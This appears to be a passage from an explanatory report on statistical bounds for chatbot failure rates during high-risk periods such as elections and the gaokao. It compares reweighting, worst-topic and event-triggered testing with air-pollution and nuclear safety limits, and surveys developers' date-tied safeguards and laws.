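Reweighting is much cheaper because the developer tests each topic only once. Suppose a model passes 30,000 election prompts and 300,000 prompts on everything else with no failures. To get two bounds that hold jointly with 95% confidence, the developer allows each a 2.5% chance of error. Since $\ln(1/0.025) \approx 3.69$, the bounds are

$$f_{\text{elections}} \le \frac{3.69}{30{,}000} \approx \frac{12.3}{100{,}000}, \qquad f_{\text{other}} \le \frac{3.69}{300{,}000} \approx \frac{1.23}{100{,}000}$$

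If elections make up a share $w$ of requests, the overall failure rate per 100,000 is at most

$$12.3\,w + 1.23\,(1-w)$$

| Share of requests about elections | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.28 |
| 5% | 1.78 |
| 20% | 3.4 |
| Any share | 12.3 |

The last row is the worst-topic bound. An average can't exceed its largest component, so the overall rate stays below 12.3 whatever people ask about, as long as every request belongs to a tested topic. The developer doesn't have to forecast the mix of topics, but the bound is seven times as high as the one for a day with 5% election requests.

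Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives tighter bounds from the same test because it uses the fact that all 330,000 prompts passed. Its bounds are 0.99 at an election share of 0.5%, 0.95 at 5%, and 10 for any mix. The separate bounds are more practical if a prompt fails. One failure among the election prompts raises the election bound to 18.6 and the bound for a 5% election share to 2.1, while the bound for other topics stays at 1.23.

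The table below compares the cost of a bound of 1 in 100,000 if no prompt fails and the developer publishes nothing otherwise.

| Method | Assumption | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual bound | The test mix matches the year's mix | 300,000 |
| Twelve monthly tests | Each test mix matches that month's mix | 3.6 million |
| Reweighting, two topics | Topic failure rates stay fixed, and elections are at most 10% of requests | 330,000 |
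| Worst topic, two topics | Topic failure rates stay fixed | 600,000 |
| Worst topic, 50 topics | Topic failure rates stay fixed | 15 million |

To reweight results for a future period, the developer has to predict the shares. Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic wrote that it expected the share of election conversations to increase, but it didn't publish a number. In this example, a bad forecast has little effect on the bound, because each extra percentage point of election conversations adds only 0.11. A developer who expected a 1% share would have claimed a bound of 1.34, when a 5% share requires 1.78.

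Testing elections heavily also protects the developer against a poor forecast. With only 1,500 election prompts, about their ordinary share of a 300,000-prompt test, the election bound would be 246 per 100,000 and each percentage point would add about 2.4.

A provider can also count topics during the event. In *CORA* (2026), a method for controlling AI agents that operate phone apps, the weights come from how often each app appears in a recent sample that doesn't need grading. On the morning of an election, a provider could sort a few thousand requests by topic and recalculate the bound within hours. *CORA* also caps the weights, which could make a bound too low if a topic had grown by more than the cap. The paper doesn't claim that reweighting fully restores the original guarantee.

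Estimated shares also have sampling error. In *Certify or Refuse* (2026), the allowance for this error grows roughly with $\sqrt{K/N}$, where $K$ is the number of topics and $N$ the number of requests counted. Going from two topics to 50 makes the allowance about five times as large for the same sample. This increase matters little for a provider with millions of requests, but a researcher with a few thousand donated conversations would have to use broad topics.

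### When answers within a topic get worse

Reweighting and the worst-topic bound both assume that the election bound of 12.3 still holds on Election Day. Suppose people start asking who won, and the failure rate on election requests rises to 300 per 100,000. If election requests are 5% of traffic, they alone produce 15 failures per 100,000 total requests. That exceeds both the reweighted bound of 1.78 and the worst-topic bound of 12.3, which was supposed to hold for any mix of topics.

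*Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that when the requests within a group change, the group's error bound can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new requests, which is roughly the fraction of requests that are of a new kind. This formula is little help with rare failures, because it allows for the possibility that the model might fail on every new request. If 1% of election requests are new, it raises the election bound from 12.3 to 1,012 per 100,000. The paper uses the formula mainly as a reason to recalibrate on fresh data.

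*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measured a failure of this kind. A threshold for declining uncertain questions was set to keep a model's error rate within 10%. The error rate rose to 20.3% when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but was 7.8% when they were worded more formally. Recalibrating for the reasoning prompts reduced the share of questions the model answered from 67% to 36%. The experiment changed the prompt format, whereas during an event users change what they ask.

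A developer can allow for changes within a topic by adding a safety margin. Multiplying only the election bound by ten gives 123 per 100,000 for that topic and 7.3 per 100,000 overall when elections make up 5% of traffic. Multiplying the overall bound by ten would give 17.8, which is needlessly high if recipes and programming haven't changed.

There is little evidence about how large the factor should be. Williams and colleagues used conversations from December and January to forecast failure rates in March. They estimate that, without the technical flaws in their simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They also made forecasts from WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and these were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. Factors of two or three may therefore be reasonable for gradual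 changes in traffic. However, neither forecast covered a national election in the US, and an average over many categories of misbehavior can hide a large change in one topic.

Fresh prompts from the event can replace the guess. If 3,000 election requests sampled on the day produce no failures, the election bound is again 123 per 100,000 and the overall bound is 7.3, provided the other topics haven't changed. That is the same result as a tenfold margin, but now there is evidence for it. However, graders have to judge 3,000 responses quickly, and they may not yet know the right answers.

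Li and colleagues show how a cheap automated grader, such as another language model, can reduce the number of outputs people need to check while keeping the bound valid. This would lower the cost of testing during an event. Their method bounds the chance of a new kind of failure. If the mix of inputs is fixed, that chance can only fall as testing continues. An event can raise it again, so a developer shouldn't simply add Election Day prompts to a test that began in July.

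### What an annual rate is good for

The annual failure rate multiplied by the year's volume gives the expected number of failures. A chatbot with a billion requests a year and an annual failure rate of 1 in 100,000 will produce about 10,000 failures. If each failure does equal harm, the total harm is the same whether the failures come in one week or over the whole year, and a developer choosing between two models should pick the one with the lower annual rate.

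The choice can change if failures in some weeks do more harm. Suppose model A fails once per 100,000 requests in every week. Model B fails only 0.5 times per 100,000 in 51 weeks but 20 times in election week. With equal traffic each week, B's annual rate is 0.875, so B is better if all failures count equally. If a failure in election week does $h$ times as much harm as one in any other week, A is better when

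$$51 + h < 51 \times 0.5 + 20h$$

which is true for any $h$ above about 1.34. Someone who thinks that a wrong answer about voting is even 50% worse in election week than a typical failure at other times should therefore prefer A. A buyer who saw only the annual bounds would have no reason to.

A failure can do more harm in the week of a deadline because there is no time left to correct it. A voter who is given the wrong registration deadline in spring has months to find the right one, but the same mistake the day before the deadline can keep them from voting. A mistake just before a tax deadline is also hard to correct in time, but a late taxpayer can usually still file and pay a penalty. Wrong answers to most homework questions do even less harm, although a student can't retake every exam.

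The same number of errors can also do more harm when they are clustered. A thousand wrong polling dates would probably not change any result if they were spread over many states and years, but in one district they could exceed the margin in a close race.

Many failures at once can also overwhelm the people who deal with them. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million requests a day, failures rise from 15 on an ordinary day to 60 when election requests surge. If the provider's staff can handle 40 a day, 20 people must wait, although the annual average is still about 15. The same could happen to an election office or a crisis line that receives the chatbot's referrals. This is a stronger reason to limit the number of failures per day than to limit the rate, since a rise in volume alone would cause the same problem.

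### Arbitrary dates, small samples and shocks

A fair objection to period bounds is that a developer may choose the periods to suit the result. If election requests rise from 0.5% to 5% of traffic for one day, the reweighted bound is 1.78 for that day but 1.30 for the whole month, so a developer who wanted a smaller bound would report the month.

Fixing the dates before the test prevents this, and public calendars list early voting, tax deadlines and national exams. A developer can also define the period by its traffic instead of its dates. With the topic bounds above, the overall failure rate is below 2 per 100,000 whenever less than 7% of requests are about elections. Anyone with access to the logs can check that condition on any day.

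Short periods also supply little data, which matters most to outside researchers. A large provider receives enough requests in an hour, and its main cost is grading them. Neither group needs to test all 52 weeks, because the largest growth ratio of any topic in a week shows whether that week needs attention. The start of the school holidays hardly changes the bound, but a tenfold rise in election requests requires more election prompts.

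Shocks are harder to bound by period because no one knows in advance when they will happen. A worst-topic bound still covers a sudden change in the mix of topics if the test included the topics involved. For changes within a topic, the developer can commit to testing after a trigger instead of on a set date, for example by grading 3,000 fresh requests whenever a topic's share triples within a day. Until those requests are graded, the developer has no valid bound for that topic and should probably tell users so. In *U.S. elections readiness*, Anthropic describes planning for possible election scenarios but acknowledges that it can't anticipate every use.

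### Limits for air pollution and nuclear plants

Air pollution regulators use an annual limit and a daily one together. For fine particles in US air, the annual limit is 9.0 micrograms per cubic meter and the 24-hour limit is 35 (EPA, 2024). Suppose a town has 350 days at 7 micrograms and 15 days of stagnant winter air at 50. Its annual average is 8.8, which meets the annual limit, but 15 days are well above the daily one. A town with 20 micrograms every day meets the daily limit but exceeds the annual one.

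Both limits can be exceeded for a time without a violation. Regulators judge the annual limit on a three-year average at each monitoring site (State of Indiana, 2025). For the daily limit, they average the 98th percentile of each year's readings over three years, so about seven days a year can exceed 35. A bound on a chatbot's failure rate with the same allowance could leave out all of election week.

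Whether to use two limits also depends on the hazard. For coarser particles, known as PM10, the primary standard has only a 24-hour limit, according to Harvard EELP's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026). Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the 2024 decision to lower the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9.

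Comparing chatbots with air pollution is useful mainly for the idea of setting limits on two time scales. Instruments measure air pollution directly, so a daily limit needs little extra evidence. But to show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 for a single day, a tester needs as many prompts without a failure as for a whole year.

Nuclear regulation is a closer comparison because it also deals with rare failures. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers it unacceptable for any one person's risk of death from accidents to exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. One day at ten times the usual risk raises the annual total by only 2.5%, so an operator could justify almost any short period of danger by averaging it over the year.

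The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* doesn't accept that argument by itself. An operator may exceed the annualized level for a limited time, but has to assess and justify the period explicitly. The justification can't rest only on averaging over a longer period, or only on the short duration. Inspectors also look for closer monitoring, temporary emergency arrangements and a way to reverse the situation, and they are wary of operators who keep extending the period.

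Election week doesn't fit this principle perfectly, because elections are expected. The draft excludes routine and expected variation, such as process start-up or maintenance, which the ordinary safety case has to cover. But the guide that ONR inspectors have used since October 2025 includes maintenance among its examples of temporary risk, and under it the regulator generally doesn't accept short duration alone as a justification.

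ONR doesn't set a separate numerical limit for each day. A chatbot developer could do the same by publishing an annual bound with a written justification for each known period of higher risk. Each justification would state the expected size of the increase and the extra safeguards. This would cost far less than twelve monthly tests, but readers would have to judge the justifications for themselves.

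### Safeguards tied to dates

AI companies already change their products for particular events. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes banners that appear when users ask Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. For the US midterms, the banner linked to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works, and Anthropic planned a similar one for Brazil. A banner gives the user a second source, so a wrong answer is less likely to keep someone from voting, but the banner doesn't make Claude's answer more accurate.

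Anthropic announced in October that Claude would start showing live results and voting information from official sources, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). This should reduce errors on the questions people ask on Election Day, but it also means that tests from before October were run on a different product.

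The company's published election test, from April, used 600 prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Zero failures on 600 prompts would support a bound of 1 in 200 if real election conversations had the same mix. But harmful requests were probably less than 1% of those conversations in September 2026, so the bound depends almost entirely on the 300 legitimate prompts, which support only about 1 in 100. If election requests failed that often on a day when they made up 5% of traffic, they would add 50 failures per 100,000 total requests.

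Anthropic also checked how often the models searched the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of more than 600 prompts and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The remaining answers came from training data, which is enough to explain how a primary works but not to report who won. Anthropic bans the use of Claude for deceptive campaigns and voter fraud year-round.

Chinese companies stopped several chatbots from answering questions about photos during the exam hours of the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, from June 7 to 10, 2025, so that students couldn't photograph the exam and get solutions. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, reports that the companies disabled functions including picture recognition. According to TechSpot, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao didn't answer test questions in photos, while Tencent and Moonshot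 disabled photo recognition completely in Yuanbao and Kimi.

A chatbot that refuses only exam questions has to recognize them, and it will miss some. Disabling the whole feature avoids that problem, but it also blocks people who want to identify a plant or translate a menu. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that some university students lost access to tools they needed. If a test counts unnecessary refusals as failures, disabling the feature raises the failure rate during the exam.

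The companies planned similar limits for 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* describes a block on solving questions from photos during set time slots. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that ByteDance said Doubao would remain available with some features restricted. The gaokao suits this kind of safeguard because everyone knows the hours, the risky feature is easy to separate from the rest, and most people can wait until the exam ends. A blanket refusal would do more harm during an election, because voters can't wait until after Election Day to learn where to vote.

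### What developers and laws specify

Developers seldom say what period their published safety results cover. The scores in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they aren't rates for any week or year. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 1.3% of the difficult self-harm prompts, about 350 times the rate of 3.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured in ordinary traffic.

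Williams and colleagues come closest to stating a period. Before looking at the results, they fixed March 12 to 26, 2026, as the window for checking their GPT-5.4 forecast. One of their predictions works much like a period bound, though most of their forecasts are estimates without an upper bound. They predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies in that window. With 700,000 conversations, a type that common would appear at least ten times with 99.5% probability. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared ten times, and they found no new type.

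The result applies only to the sampled traffic, which excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If a student uploaded a photo of a worksheet the night before an exam, that conversation would not be in the sample, even if it took place in those two weeks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) count requests instead of days. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a dangerous reply, then use the ten highest estimates to predict the worst case in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

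To convert such a forecast into a period, a developer needs to know how quickly requests of that kind arrive. At 10,000 a week, 90,000 requests take nine weeks to arrive, but during an event that raises the rate tenfold, they take about six days. The method also assumes that the test prompts and later requests have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release can partly correct a mismatch, but note that this doesn't handle changes over time.

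Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets a maximum failure rate for chatbot answers, so neither has to specify whether such a limit would apply to a day, a month or a year. SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which could in principle include election weeks and exam seasons, but most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act.
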